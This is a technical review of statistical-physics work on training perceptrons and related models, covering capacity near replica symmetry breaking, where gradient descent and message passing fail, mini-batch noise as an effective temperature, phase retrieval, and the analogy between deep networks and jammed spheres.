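A reliable comparison needs larger systems and the exact capacity. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024) provided both in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*. They solved the full replica symmetry breaking equations numerically, approximating the smooth function x(q) by a step function with many steps (100 in the examples they plot).

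The equations become difficult to solve at the capacity itself, where the solutions shrink to a point. Annesi and colleagues therefore worked at lower densities and followed a quantity called the reduced pressure,

$$\tilde p=-\frac1\alpha\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\kappa},$$

which measures how fast the entropy S falls as the obstacles grow. Close to capacity, the width of the remaining free region is proportional to the distance from capacity. Its volume is this width to the power N, so S contains the logarithm of the distance, and the derivative of S is proportional to one over the distance. A plot of $1/\tilde p$ against α should therefore approach a straight line that reaches zero at the capacity. Nobody has proved this scaling, but the numerical solutions follow it.

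*Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models* (Annesi, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, plots the capacity for κ = −0.5 at about 4.70. This agrees with Stojnic's lowest value of 4.698, obtained by a different method.

For the simulations, Annesi and colleagues trained perceptrons with the cross-entropy loss. Its value for one pattern with gap h is

$$\ell(h)=\frac1\gamma\log\left(1+e^{-\gamma h}\right),$$

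where γ sets how sharply the loss changes around h = 0. Unlike the squared hinge loss, it is never exactly zero, so satisfied patterns keep pulling weakly on the weights. Descent can then carry the weights past the edge of the solution region and into its interior. Annesi and colleagues used a learning rate of 1, stopped as soon as all constraints held, and gave up after 2 million passes through the patterns. They also define the squared hinge loss, but their plots show results only for cross-entropy.

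| | κ = −0.5 | κ = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of weights | 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 100, 150, 200 and 300 |
| Replica-symmetric bound | 4.77 | 43.8 |
| Capacity | 4.70 | 36.4 (Stojnic) |
| Lowest density marked on the plot | 4.5 | 28 |

At both margins, the drop in the fraction of successful runs was steeper for larger N and occurred clearly below capacity. If the plots cover the whole drop, gradient descent falls short of capacity by at most about 4% at κ = −0.5 and 23% at κ = −1.5.

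Random variation in the capacity cannot explain the result at κ = −0.5. For 4,000 weights, the densities from 4.5 to 4.7 span 800 patterns, while the capacity varies between samples by roughly √4,000, or 63, patterns. The result at κ = −1.5 is less certain because the perceptrons had at most 300 weights. The limit on training time may also make the measured thresholds slightly too low, since training slows near the threshold.

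For the perceptron, Annesi and colleagues had most success when they let the length of the weight vector vary during training and rescaled it only to count violations. They do not say whether the loss used the rescaled weights, and the answer affects what a failed run means. If it did, the loss was non-convex and descent could get trapped. Otherwise, descent was heading for the minimum of a convex function, and a failed run shows only that the weights at this minimum, once rescaled, still violate some constraints.

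They found a similar shortfall in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit receives a separate part of the input, and only the first layer is trained. This network is non-convex even at zero margin. With the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, the replica-symmetric estimate of the capacity is 2.934 patterns per weight. One-step replica symmetry breaking lowers the estimate to 2.664, and full breaking gives the exact value, 2.650. In networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights, gradient descent again stopped finding solutions below the exact capacity.

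### Gaps in the overlap

Annesi and colleagues also examined whether the typical solutions have an overlap gap, a range of overlaps that typical pairs never have, because this property matters for algorithms. With full symmetry breaking there is no gap, and two typical solutions can have any overlap between a smallest and a largest value. In other phases, x(q) has a plateau between two values of q, and the gap is the range between them.

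One-step breaking always produces such a gap, and the Gardner phase has one too, along with a continuous range of larger overlaps. To find where the gap first appears as the density rises out of the full-breaking phase, Annesi and colleagues computed the slope of the overlap as a function of x. This slope becomes infinite at the transition and then turns negative. The true slope cannot be negative because x is a cumulative probability, so the function must jump. They found no gap at κ = −1.27 and α ≈ 18, but found one at κ = −1.4 and α ≈ 26.7.

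This gap concerns only typical solutions. David Gamarnik introduced a stronger condition, the overlap gap property, that covers all solutions. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for m solutions. It holds if there is a range of overlaps, from q to q + ε, such that for large N there are almost never m solutions whose pairwise overlaps all lie in the range. The condition is easier to meet for larger m, so the overlap gap can appear at a lower density.

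The property rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the patterns change slightly. In the simplest version of the argument, for m = 2, we gradually turn one set of patterns into a second, independent set and run the algorithm at every stage. The overlap between the first output and the current one starts at 1 and ends at a low value. If the algorithm is stable, this overlap changes in small steps, so at some stage it must fall inside the forbidden range. At least one of the two outputs is then not a solution. A complete proof needs the gap to hold for solutions to different pattern sets along the way, as well as for solutions to the same set.

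Benedetti and colleagues list approximate message passing, Langevin dynamics and low-degree polynomials among the methods shown to be stable in various problems. Researchers only conjecture that the overlap gap property stops every efficient algorithm, and systems of linear equations over the numbers 0 and 1 are a known exception. They can have the gap, but Gaussian elimination still solves them quickly.

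In perceptrons with weights restricted to ±1, the two kinds of gap begin at different densities. Typical solutions have an overlap gap at every positive density, but Annesi and colleagues cite a conjecture that the full overlap gap property begins only at α ≈ 0.77. Algorithms find solutions at lower densities by reaching rare clusters that uniform sampling of solutions would almost never find.

Some perceptrons with binary weights also have far larger hard regions than the spherical one, where gradient descent falls short by only a few percent. In one variant, every normalised product must lie between −b and b. For small b, solutions exist up to a density of α ≈ 1/log₂(1/b), but Benedetti and colleagues report that the best algorithm with a guarantee works only up to a density of order b². For b = 0.01, the first limit is about 0.15 and the second is of order 0.0001.

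### Message passing

The gap in typical overlaps matters because of an approximate message passing algorithm that Ahmed El Alaoui and Mark Sellke analysed for the negative perceptron in 2022. Algorithms of this kind keep an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. In each round they calculate how far each constraint is from being satisfied, adjust the weights accordingly, and subtract a correction for the influence that a pattern had on its own estimate in the previous round.

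The incremental version that El Alaoui and Sellke used builds the weight vector from zero in many small steps, chosen using x(q). As the vector grows, its squared length divided by N passes through the possible overlaps in turn, so the construction needs a continuous range of overlaps. According to Annesi and colleagues, the algorithm provably finds a solution at any density below capacity if the typical overlaps have no gap.

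At κ = −0.5, the calculated phase diagram has no gap before capacity. Message passing should therefore find solutions throughout the range where gradient descent fails. The hard region at this margin would then reflect a weakness of gradient descent rather than a property of the problem. This conclusion combines a theorem with a numerical solution of the replica equations, so it isn't a complete proof. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether smarter algorithms can close the gap they measured.

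For strongly negative margins the question is open, because a gap appears before capacity. Part of the region with a gap can still be solved indirectly, because a solution for a larger margin also satisfies every smaller one. For example, to solve the problem with margin −2 and α = 18, one can use message passing to find a solution with margin −1.27, where there is no gap at this density. One can also add extra patterns, find weights that satisfy all the patterns, and then ignore the extra ones.

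Annesi and colleagues conclude that parts of the phases with a typical overlap gap should not have the full overlap gap property. But at κ = −2 the capacity is about 125, so this trick alone leaves most of the satisfiable densities uncovered.

### Linear programming and diffusion

Montanari, Zhong and Zhou analysed a simpler method whose guarantee does not depend on the overlap distribution. If weights can have any length, those that satisfy all constraints form a polytope around the origin. The method picks a random direction and uses linear programming to find the polytope's farthest point in that direction. If this point is at least √N from the origin, shrinking it to length √N gives a solution, because shrinking brings negative products closer to zero.

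For random labels, a standard comparison argument for Gaussian matrices gives a threshold of α = 1/Φ(κ) for this method, the density at which a random weight vector violates as many constraints as it has weights.

| Margin κ | Linear programming threshold | Capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.24 | 4.70 | 69% |
| −1 | 6.30 | 12.3 | 51% |
| −1.5 | 15.0 | 36.4 | 41% |
| −3 | 741 | 2,526 | 29% |

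Gradient descent does much better in the simulations. At κ = −0.5, its success rate drops only beyond α ≈ 4.5. Montanari and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on the capacity that agree to leading order as κ goes to minus infinity, so the gap between their linear programming method and the capacity in that limit does not come from loose bounds.

Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling Through Algorithmic Diffusion in Non-Convex Perceptron Problems*, set a more demanding goal. They wanted to draw a solution uniformly from the whole set, which would also make typical solutions accessible. Their method resembles the diffusion models that generate images. Imagine a hidden solution W* that one observes only through noise,

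$$\mathbf h(t)=t\,W^*+\sqrt t\,\mathbf g,$$

where **g** is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. At t = 0 the observation contains no information. As t grows, the signal outgrows the noise, until only one solution fits.

One can generate such an observation without knowing any solution in advance. Start at **h** = 0 and repeatedly add random noise and a small multiple of a weighted average of the solutions, where each solution's weight depends on how well it fits the current **h**. The final weights are then a uniform sample. The difficult part is computing the weighted average, which Straziota and colleagues estimate by approximate message passing.

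The replica method predicts when sampling with message passing works. For each t, it gives a function of the overlap between the estimate and the hidden solution. If the function's highest maximum is the one at the smallest overlap, message passing finds the right average. At κ = −2.5 and α = 278, a second maximum appears at a larger overlap as t increases, and eventually becomes the higher one. Message passing stays at the first maximum, so the sampling fails.

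Straziota and colleagues found that uniform sampling by this method starts to fail exactly where replica symmetry breaks. At κ = −0.5, the stability condition puts that point near α = 4, so gradient descent still finds solutions at densities where this method can no longer sample them uniformly. Finding one solution is therefore easier than finding a typical one. For weights restricted to ±1, uniform sampling by this method fails at every density.

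### Star-shaped regions of solutions

Gradient descent may do as well as it does because solutions with a large margin hold the solution set together. To see how, take two solutions x and y with margin k and overlap q. The point halfway between them on a straight line has products of at least k, but it lies inside the sphere. Stretching it to length √N divides the products by √((1+q)/2), which makes negative products more negative. The whole arc between x and y therefore satisfies the required margin κ if

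$$k\ge\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{1+q}{2}} .$$

When κ = −0.5, the arc between two solutions with overlap q = 0.5 satisfies every constraint if both solutions have margins of at least −0.433. Typical solutions have many gaps that are only just positive, so they do not meet this condition, and the arc between two of them violates some constraints.

A solution y with a larger margin k′ can still have a clear arc to a solution x that only just satisfies the constraints. If p is their overlap, it is enough that

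$$k'\ge p\,\kappa .$$

For κ = −0.5 and p = 0.5, this means a margin of at least −0.25. If y has such a margin, two typical solutions whose direct arc is blocked can be connected through y.

A set is star-shaped if it contains a point that can be joined to every other point by a direct path that stays inside the set. Such points form the kernel. According to Annesi, the solutions of the negative perceptron form a star-shaped set at low density. Large-margin solutions lie in the kernel, and the arcs from them to almost any other solution stay inside the set. At α = 1 and κ = −0.5, for example, solutions with margin −0.1 belong to the kernel.

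Annesi tested this on solutions found by the classical perceptron algorithm, simulated annealing, and gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The arcs ran from each solution to a large-margin one found by message passing. The simulations confirmed that the connections predicted for typical solutions also exist for those that algorithms find.

The choice of algorithm still affects where the solutions lie. At α = 1 with 1,000 weights, the perceptron algorithm with a small learning rate found solutions that were farther apart than typical ones, with higher barriers on the direct arcs between them. Increasing the learning rate brought the solutions closer together until these arcs had no barriers.

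A star-shaped set is connected, which explains why solutions found from different starting points can be connected. But the loss can still have local minima outside the set, so the star shape doesn't explain why gradient descent finds these solutions.

The star also becomes harder to maintain near capacity because large-margin solutions disappear first. At κ = −0.5 and α = 4.5, no solution has a margin above about −0.48, so the condition for a clear arc guarantees a connection only to solutions with an overlap of at least 0.95.

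Annesi extended the calculation for arcs between solutions of equal margin to full symmetry breaking. The overlap then varies from pair to pair, so the required margin becomes a range of values. As the density approaches capacity, solutions that are certain to have clear arcs between them disappear. Annesi did not study the kernel itself in this phase, which leaves open how the star breaks up and whether the breakup is related to the gradient-descent threshold.

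### Why theory has not predicted the threshold

In principle, the dynamical mean-field equations determine the threshold, but numerical solutions do not yet extend to late enough times. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the threshold from the arrangement of solutions or minima, without following the path of gradient descent.

For perceptrons with binary weights, one can roughly predict where good algorithms stop working by calculating when rare regions with an unusually high density of solutions break up. For continuous weights, Annesi and colleagues report that the same calculation predicts a threshold that simple algorithms can easily exceed.

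For soft spheres in infinitely many dimensions, by contrast, the estimates based on the replica method seem too high. Two such estimates put the density at which gradient descent first leaves some spheres overlapping at 6.26 and 6.87. Extrapolations from simulations give much lower values, 4.2 by Manacorda and Zamponi and 5.37 by Charbonneau and Morse.

Annesi and colleagues suggest that the perceptron's threshold depends on highly atypical solutions. Gradient-based methods seem to find these solutions more readily, but they may become inaccessible while typical solutions still exist. The usual replica calculation describes typical solutions, so it would miss this transition. If the explanation is right, predicting the threshold requires knowing which rare solutions a given algorithm tends to find, and this can depend on the loss. Training with cross-entropy, for example, makes solutions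 that withstand small changes to the weights more likely.

Kent-Dobias has proposed a less ambitious approach that gives bounds instead of an exact threshold. Descent tends to get stuck in marginal minima, which can be a tiny minority of all minima. Counting only the marginal ones gives the range of losses at which they exist, and one expects algorithms to stop within that range. Kent-Dobias tested this on sums of squared random functions, where both gradient descent and a message-passing algorithm ended inside the predicted range. The perceptron's loss is also a sum of squares, but only over violated constraints, so the result does not carry over directly.

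In *The geometry of jamming algorithms in the random Lorentz gas*, Folena, Charbonneau and colleagues (2025) asked whether geometry alone could determine where an algorithm ends up. They studied algorithms that enlarge the tracer, moving it when necessary, until it can't grow further at any nearby position (*Jamming the Random Lorentz Gas*). In the perceptron, this corresponds to raising the margin until it reaches a local maximum. Some of the inscribed spheres that Kent-Dobias counts in the perceptron's solution set correspond to these maxima.

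Folena, Charbonneau and colleagues compared greedy rules, which make the largest available improvement at each step, with reluctant rules, which make small ones. The tracer jammed at markedly different densities under the two kinds of rule, but the contact forces followed the same universal distribution. Geometry therefore seems to determine the critical behaviour at jamming, while the jamming density depends on the rule for choosing steps.

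## Training with noise and with data that contain a signal

Practical training differs from plain gradient descent on random labels in two ways. Each step uses only a small random part of the data, called a mini-batch, which makes the path of the weights noisy. The labels also follow some rule, so the data contain a signal to learn. Either difference might move the weights out of a region where plain gradient descent would get trapped, and when training succeeds, it is not always obvious which was responsible.

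### Mini-batches in the mean-field equations

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) sums the gradients from a random subset of the patterns instead of all of them. *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) represents this subset with a variable $s_\mu(t)$, which is 1 if pattern μ is in the current batch and 0 otherwise. In ordinary SGD, each pattern enters each batch independently with probability b.

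This rule has no useful continuous-time version. As the learning rate (the step size) goes to zero, the weights barely move over thousands of batches, so the differences between batches average out. Mignacco and colleagues therefore also study persistent SGD, where a pattern outside the batch enters at rate 1/τ and a pattern inside leaves at rate (1 − b)/(bτ). With b = 0.3 and τ = 2, a pattern spends on average 2 units of time outside the batch and 0.86 inside, so 30% of the patterns are active at any moment.

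Their derivation extends the one for the perceptron. For random labels, the only change is that s(t) multiplies the force f(h(t)) wherever it appears, because a pattern pulls only while it is in the batch. The covariance of the noise, for example, becomes

$$M_C(t,t')=\alpha\,\langle s(t)\,s(t')\,f(h(t))\,f(h(t'))\rangle ,$$

where the average also runs over random histories of s. Setting b = 1 gives back gradient flow. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) derives the discrete-time equations rigorously for Gaussian data.

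Mignacco and colleagues applied the method to data with a signal. Their inputs form two clouds with opposite centres, and each input is labelled by its cloud. Multiplying each input by its label moves all patterns into one cloud, ξ = v/√N + z, where v is a hidden vector of length √N and z is random. With 500 weights and a variance of 0.5 for the components of z, the shared part of each pattern has length 1 and the random part has length about 16. The shared part still matters because it adds the same amount to every gap. Weights equal to v would classify 92% of new inputs correctly.

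For 500 weights and 1,000 patterns, the solutions of the equations matched simulations at b = 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The perceptron could classify every training pattern correctly but make errors on new inputs. Smaller batches reduced these errors late in training but slowed training down. A penalty on the length of the weight vector had a similar effect without slowing training.

The noise plays no part in finding the signal in this example. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the sum of all the patterns already points roughly towards v. Starting from zero weights, full-batch descent reaches the lowest achievable error in a single step. Further training increases the error as the weights begin to fit the random parts of the patterns, and small batches limit this increase.

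A second example adds a third cloud in the middle and uses a network that squares the product of weights and input. This problem is non-convex, and the weight vectors x and −x work equally well. A random start has an overlap of only about 1/√N with v, so a network with infinitely many weights would never do better than chance. Mignacco and colleagues had to add the small starting overlap of a finite system to the equations by hand. The solutions then agreed with simulations at late times, and the discrepancy at intermediate times shrank as the number of weights increased from 500 to 10,000.

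### Batch noise as a temperature

Physicists call the equilibrium link between correlation and response the fluctuation–dissipation relation. If $\bar C(t)$ is the correlation between the weights at two times a distance t apart, divided by its value at t = 0, and $\bar\chi(t)$ is the response to a small constant push over that time, divided by the same value, then

$$\bar\chi(t)=\frac{1-\bar C(t)}{T}.$$

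A plot of $\bar\chi$ against $\bar C$ is a straight line, and its slope gives the temperature T.

Although SGD is not a thermal process, Mignacco and Urbani (2021) made the same plot for it in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using the two-cloud data and the squared hinge loss with a positive margin. When there are too many patterns to satisfy them all, the loss has a single minimum and the weights fluctuate around it. For ordinary SGD, the plot was a straight line. At α = 6, with a tenth of the patterns in each batch and a learning rate of 0.1, the effective temperature was 0.015.

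Persistent SGD gave a temperature of about 0.2 in an example with α = 8 and b = 0.2, but only over times long enough to renew the batch. Over shorter times there was no single temperature. The noise is stronger because the weights have time to fit the current batch and are then a poor fit for the patterns that replace it.

A short calculation explains much of the behaviour of ordinary SGD. The pull of a random batch on one weight differs from its average by a random amount, and for the squared hinge loss the variance of this amount is 2b(1 − b)H/N. If we treat the difference as thermal noise, we get the rough estimate

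$$T\approx \Delta t\;b(1-b)\,\frac HN ,$$

where Δt is the learning rate and H/N the loss per weight. The temperature should therefore rise with the learning rate, as Mignacco and Urbani found. It should also be highest at intermediate batch sizes, which they found and described as surprising.

The peak at intermediate batch sizes probably depends on Mignacco and Urbani's choice to sum the gradients in a batch without dividing by b, which makes the steps smaller for smaller batches. The more common choice of dividing by b changes the factor b(1 − b) to (1 − b)/b, which keeps growing as the batches shrink.

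The same convention may explain why they contradict themselves about small learning rates. They report in their results that SGD does not approach gradient flow as the learning rate goes to zero, but write in their discussion that it does. Without the division by b, the data's average contribution to the gradient shrinks by a factor b while the penalty on the weights stays the same, so SGD would approach gradient flow on a different loss.

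The estimate also shows that batch noise pushes the weights only along violated patterns, with a strength that depends on how large the violations are, whereas thermal noise is equally strong everywhere and pushes in all directions. In a trapped state, the forces from all the violated patterns cancel, but those from a random batch generally do not, so the weights keep moving. At a solution no pattern is violated, so the batch noise vanishes.

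Mignacco and Urbani found that the effective temperature fell to zero when the weights could satisfy every constraint. They call this self-annealing, after the practice of cooling a material slowly so that it settles into a better state. With thermal noise, by contrast, someone has to lower the temperature.

Since a temperature of zero gives no information about the noise earlier in the run, they also trained pairs of perceptrons from the same starting weights with different batches. The final distance between the two depended on batch size and persistence time in much the same way as the effective temperature had. Runs with more noise ended with a smaller fraction of patterns exactly on the margin. The weights still stopped on the boundary of the region of solutions, but at a point where fewer constraints restricted them, which should make the solution more robust.

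These experiments measure noise in a problem where plain descent would succeed anyway. They do not show that noise helps weights out of traps.

### Broken ergodicity without traps

In a glass, the fluctuation–dissipation relation fails because the system never reaches equilibrium, but it can also fail for a much simpler reason. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, studied linear regression, which fits N weights to M numerical labels generated by a hidden linear rule plus random noise. The loss is the squared error, which is convex.

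With more data points than weights, the relation holds and the response to a brief push fades away. With fewer, the response levels off at 1 − M/N. (Li and Goldenfeld use α for N/M, the inverse of the constraint density.) For example, with M = 400 data points and N = 1,000 weights, 60% of a push remains permanently, because 400 equations fix only 400 directions. The loss is flat along the other 600, so the weights keep their starting values along them.

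A perceptron that has satisfied all its constraints behaves the same way, with a lasting response of 1 − c. In regression every data point is an equation, so each one counts as a contact. The relaxation time near M = N also grows as the inverse square of the distance from that point, the exponent that the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for the perceptron.

So ergodicity can break without barriers, traps or aging, and a violation of the fluctuation–dissipation relation does not by itself show that a training run is glassy.

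Li and Goldenfeld also argue that this memory lets models with more weights than data generalise well. For weights that start at zero, their formula for the error on new data is

$$\left(1-\frac MN\right)r+\frac{D}{1-M/N},$$

where r is the strength of the signal and D the variance of the label noise. The second term is the damage from fitting noisy labels. It becomes infinite as M approaches N from below and falls as one adds weights, which produces the second descent of the "double descent" curve. The first term is the part of the signal that lies along the flat directions and that training never finds, and it grows as one adds weights.

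Weights that retain memory of their starting point are thus less affected by noisy labels, but they do not learn the rule any better. In most of the simulations, r and D are both 1. With these values, the formula gives an error of at least 2 whenever weights outnumber data, which is no better than setting all the weights to zero. Training can improve on zero weights in this regime only if the signal is stronger.

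SGD noise matters less in this model than Li and Goldenfeld suggest. Without a penalty on the weights, they find that it only slows training. With a penalty, they say it helps the weights escape sharp minima, but the penalised loss has only one minimum. In their equations, the batch fraction only multiplies the data term, so reducing it has the same effect on the final error as increasing the penalty.

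### Phase retrieval

Traps and a signal occur together in phase retrieval. Many optical instruments record the intensity of light but not its phase, and the task is to reconstruct the object from intensities alone. In the simplest version, a hidden vector x* of length √N produces M measurements

$$y_\mu=\frac{|\xi^\mu\cdot x^*|}{\sqrt N},$$

and one looks for weights x whose products $\hat y_\mu=\xi^\mu\cdot x/\sqrt N$ have the same magnitudes. *Phase Retrieval* (2022) describes this as training a single-layer network that squares its output. The usual loss is

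$$H(x)=\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^M\left(\hat y_\mu^2-y_\mu^2\right)^2 .$$

The lost signs make the problem non-convex, since x* and −x* both fit perfectly while points between them do not. With enough data these are the only two solutions, so zero loss means the weights have recovered the signal up to sign. A perceptron below capacity, by contrast, has a whole region of solutions.

Whether the signal can be recovered again depends on the density α = M/N. For large N, no method can do better than guessing when α is below 0.5. Recovery is possible in principle above α = 1, and approximate message passing achieves it above α = 1.13. Gradient descent needs considerably more data.

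### How a trap becomes a saddle

In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) first studied training without a signal by shuffling the labels of a problem with 16,384 weights and running gradient descent. The loss slowly approached a positive threshold energy, as in the p-spin models.

With the true labels, descent initially went to the same place. At α = 6 it stayed there. At α = 18 and 24 the loss soon fell to zero, and at α = 12 only some runs reached zero loss. These runs had no batch noise and differed from the shuffled case only in their labels, so the signal must have allowed descent to escape.

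To see how, consider the curvature that one measurement contributes along its pattern ξ. Differentiating its term in the loss twice with respect to $\hat y$ gives

$$6\hat y^2-2y^2 ,$$

which is negative when $\hat y^2$ is less than a third of $y^2$. These are measurements whose true value is large but whose current prediction is small. A large true value means that ξ has an unusually large component along x*. The measurements that bend the loss downwards therefore do so especially along the direction of the signal.

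With few measurements, random variation between directions hides this effect. As α grows, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian eventually separates from the rest, and its eigenvector acquires a definite overlap with x*. Random matrix theorists call this a BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Because the other eigenvalues of a marginal minimum extend down to zero, the one that separates is immediately negative. The minimum thus becomes a saddle whose single downhill direction leads towards the signal.

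Sarao Mannelli and colleagues observed this in a run with 2,048 weights at α = 10. After about 1,210 iterations, as the loss crossed the threshold energy, one eigenvalue separated from the others, and the weights then moved along its eigenvector to the solution.

To predict the critical density, they needed the joint distribution of true and predicted labels in the trapping minima. They approximated it with one-step replica symmetry breaking, which gave a critical density of α ≈ 13.8. In simulations with up to 8,192 weights, however, most runs had succeeded by α ≈ 7. The approximation was one possible cause, but they could not explain why the difference was so large.

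### Losing sight of the signal during descent

In *From Zero to Hero*, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) later traced much of the difference to the beginning of training. They divided each term of the loss by 1 + y², which reduces the influence of rare large measurements and lowers the thresholds. They then calculated the Hessian both at the random starting point and at the trapping minima.

At the start of gradient descent, a downhill direction towards the signal exists when α exceeds 1.13. In the trapping minima, it exists only above about 6.55 (one-step replica symmetry breaking gives 6.9). Between these two values, the landscape around a random starting point contains information about the signal, but gradient descent moves the weights to a region without it. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, the downhill direction disappears after 3 units of time.

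Whether the weights can follow the downhill direction before it disappears depends on N, because doing so from a random start takes a time proportional to log N. For infinite N, this is always too long. But a system with a million weights needs only about 1.8 times as long as one with 2,048, so even very large systems can succeed at densities where the infinite-size theory predicts failure.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation with 512 to 2,048 weights by changing where descent began:

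| Starting point | Density at which recovery becomes likely |
|---|---|
| Random | Well below 6.55, and expected to rise slowly with log N |
| Random, then held at zero overlap with the signal for 60,000 steps | About 5.5 |
| Along the softest direction of the Hessian at a random point | About 2.14 |
| Random, infinite N (theory) | 6.55 |

Holding the overlap at zero prevents the weights from using the early downhill direction, and recovery then requires much more data. This is good evidence that ordinary runs succeed because of the early direction. The remaining difference between 5.5 and 6.55 is unexplained, though Bonnaire and colleagues suspect further finite-size effects.

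Starting along the softest direction has the opposite effect, because the weights begin with a substantial overlap with the signal. Between α = 1.13 and 2.14 they still get stuck, but in states that partly resemble the signal. So there are also traps at nonzero overlap, and the calculation does not cover them.

Counting the minima has not yet filled this gap. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of minima for the same loss. At small α and zero overlap, the minima lie within a band of energies. But the calculation describes the most numerous minima, and descent may end in rarer ones.

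A perceptron with random labels has no hidden vector that a soft direction could point towards. The success of finite systems in phase retrieval is therefore no reason to expect the perceptron's gradient-descent threshold to shift in the same way.

### Stochastic gradient descent in a glassy landscape

The signal alone can open a way out of a trap, so isolating the effect of noise requires comparing algorithms on the same data. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, made this comparison for phase retrieval, mostly at densities between 2 and 3. SGD and its persistent version recovered the signal in some cases where gradient descent failed. Gradient descent could get trapped very close to the signal yet succeed from a starting point farther away.

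Those simulations used systems of limited size, and the mean-field equations for phase retrieval are hard to solve at long times. Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, avoided both problems by choosing a different measurement:

$$y_\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i<j}J^\mu_{ij}\,x_i^*x_j^* ,$$

where each J is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. As in phase retrieval, x* and −x* are the only perfect solutions for α > 1, and many poor minima surround them.

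Once the batches are known, this model's memory kernels follow from the correlation, the response and the overlap with the signal. The calculation still requires an average over random histories of the batch selection, but it avoids averaging over histories of the gaps, the step that limits calculations for the perceptron. Full-batch descent requires no random histories.

Kamali and Urbani solved the equations with a learning rate of 0.1 for b = 1, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing the gradient by b. They used 1,000 random histories and checked the case b = 0.1 with 10,000. Every run started with an overlap of 10⁻⁴ with the signal. They recorded the time until the mean squared distance to the signal fell below 0.15, and fitted a power law to estimate the density at which this time becomes infinite.

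| Fraction of data per step | Fitted recovery threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 2.28 |
| 0.2 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 |

SGD was faster at every density compared, and with b = 0.1 its fitted threshold was 19% lower. Each step also uses only a tenth of the data, so the saving in computation is even larger.

The thresholds are less certain than the difference in speed, because the recovery times for SGD cover only about a factor of ten, which is a weak basis for estimating where a power law diverges. At α = 2.28, where the fitted recovery time for gradient descent becomes infinite, SGD with b = 0.1 still recovers the signal in a finite time. Kamali and Urbani regard this as their best evidence. It depends only on the fit for gradient descent, whose recovery times cover a wider range.

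The result for b = 0.2 is puzzling. When the gradient is divided by b, the batch noise has a variance proportional to (1 − b)/b, which is 4 for b = 0.2 and 9 for b = 0.1. Yet the fitted threshold falls by only 0.02 for b = 0.2, compared with 0.44 for b = 0.1. Perhaps the noise has to exceed some minimum strength, but errors in the fits could also produce this pattern.

The fitted thresholds apply to a starting overlap of 10⁻⁴, and a smaller one could shift them. Keeping the overlap fixed while N goes to infinity gives both algorithms a head start, which in phase retrieval can let the weights use the early downhill direction before it disappears. A random start has an overlap of 10⁻⁴ when N is about 10⁸, which is too large to simulate, so Kamali and Urbani could not check the results directly.

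In this experiment, the signal provides the solution and eventually makes the poor states unstable. If the labels were random, αN equations in N unknowns would almost never have an exact solution for α > 1, and no amount of noise could bring the loss to zero. Until the poor states become unstable, gradient descent ages, whereas Kamali and Urbani find that batch noise keeps SGD in a steady state that does not slow down. When the weights reach the signal, every error is zero and the noise vanishes. Why the steady state becomes unstable at a lower density is an open question.

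### Noise without a signal

When a negative-margin perceptron is trained on random labels, the data contain no signal to help batch noise bring the weights to a solution. Mignacco and Urbani expect the noise to stop the aging of trapped weights, by analogy with glasses under continual deformation. The deformation keeps pushing a glass's particles out of the arrangements they have settled into, sometimes in avalanches. But even if the noise keeps the weights moving, they may not reach zero loss.

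The effective-temperature estimate suggests why it is hard to guess whether mini-batch noise can move the gradient-descent threshold. Just above the threshold, the trapped weights have a very small loss, so the batch noise is also very weak. But the barriers around them may be equally small, in which case the noise could still matter. At κ = −0.5, the relevant densities span a narrow range, from about 4.5, where gradient descent begins to fail, to the capacity of 4.70. Training the same perceptrons in this range with and without mini-batches would show whether noise alone can move the threshold.

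## Whether deep networks behave like jammed spheres

A deep network passes its input through several layers of units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the sum. Training such a network is a non-convex problem whatever the margin, so it might jam like a negative-margin perceptron when it has too many patterns to fit. The argument that it does has four premises:

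1. With a hinge loss, fitting the training set is a constraint satisfaction problem.
2. A sharp threshold in the number of patterns per weight separates the networks that training can fit to the data from those it cannot.
3. At the threshold, the network has the critical properties of jammed spheres.
4. Above the threshold, training is glassy.

Experiments support the sharp threshold. But ordinary deep networks jam with fewer contacts than spheres do, and their training shows only some of the behaviour of a glass.

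### Fitting as a constraint problem

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and y = ±1 its label. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, define a gap for each pattern as

$$h=y\,f(x)-\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\tfrac12,$$

and minimise the average of ½h² over the patterns, counting only those with negative gaps. This is the perceptron's loss with a nonlinear function in place of the product ξ·x/√N, so zero loss again means that every constraint holds.

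The margin ε matters less in a deep network than κ does in the perceptron, because the length of the network's weights is not fixed. Doubling the weights and bias of the last layer doubles the output, so a network that classifies every pattern correctly can reach any margin by scaling up that layer. The problem gets harder as the number of patterns per weight, α, increases.

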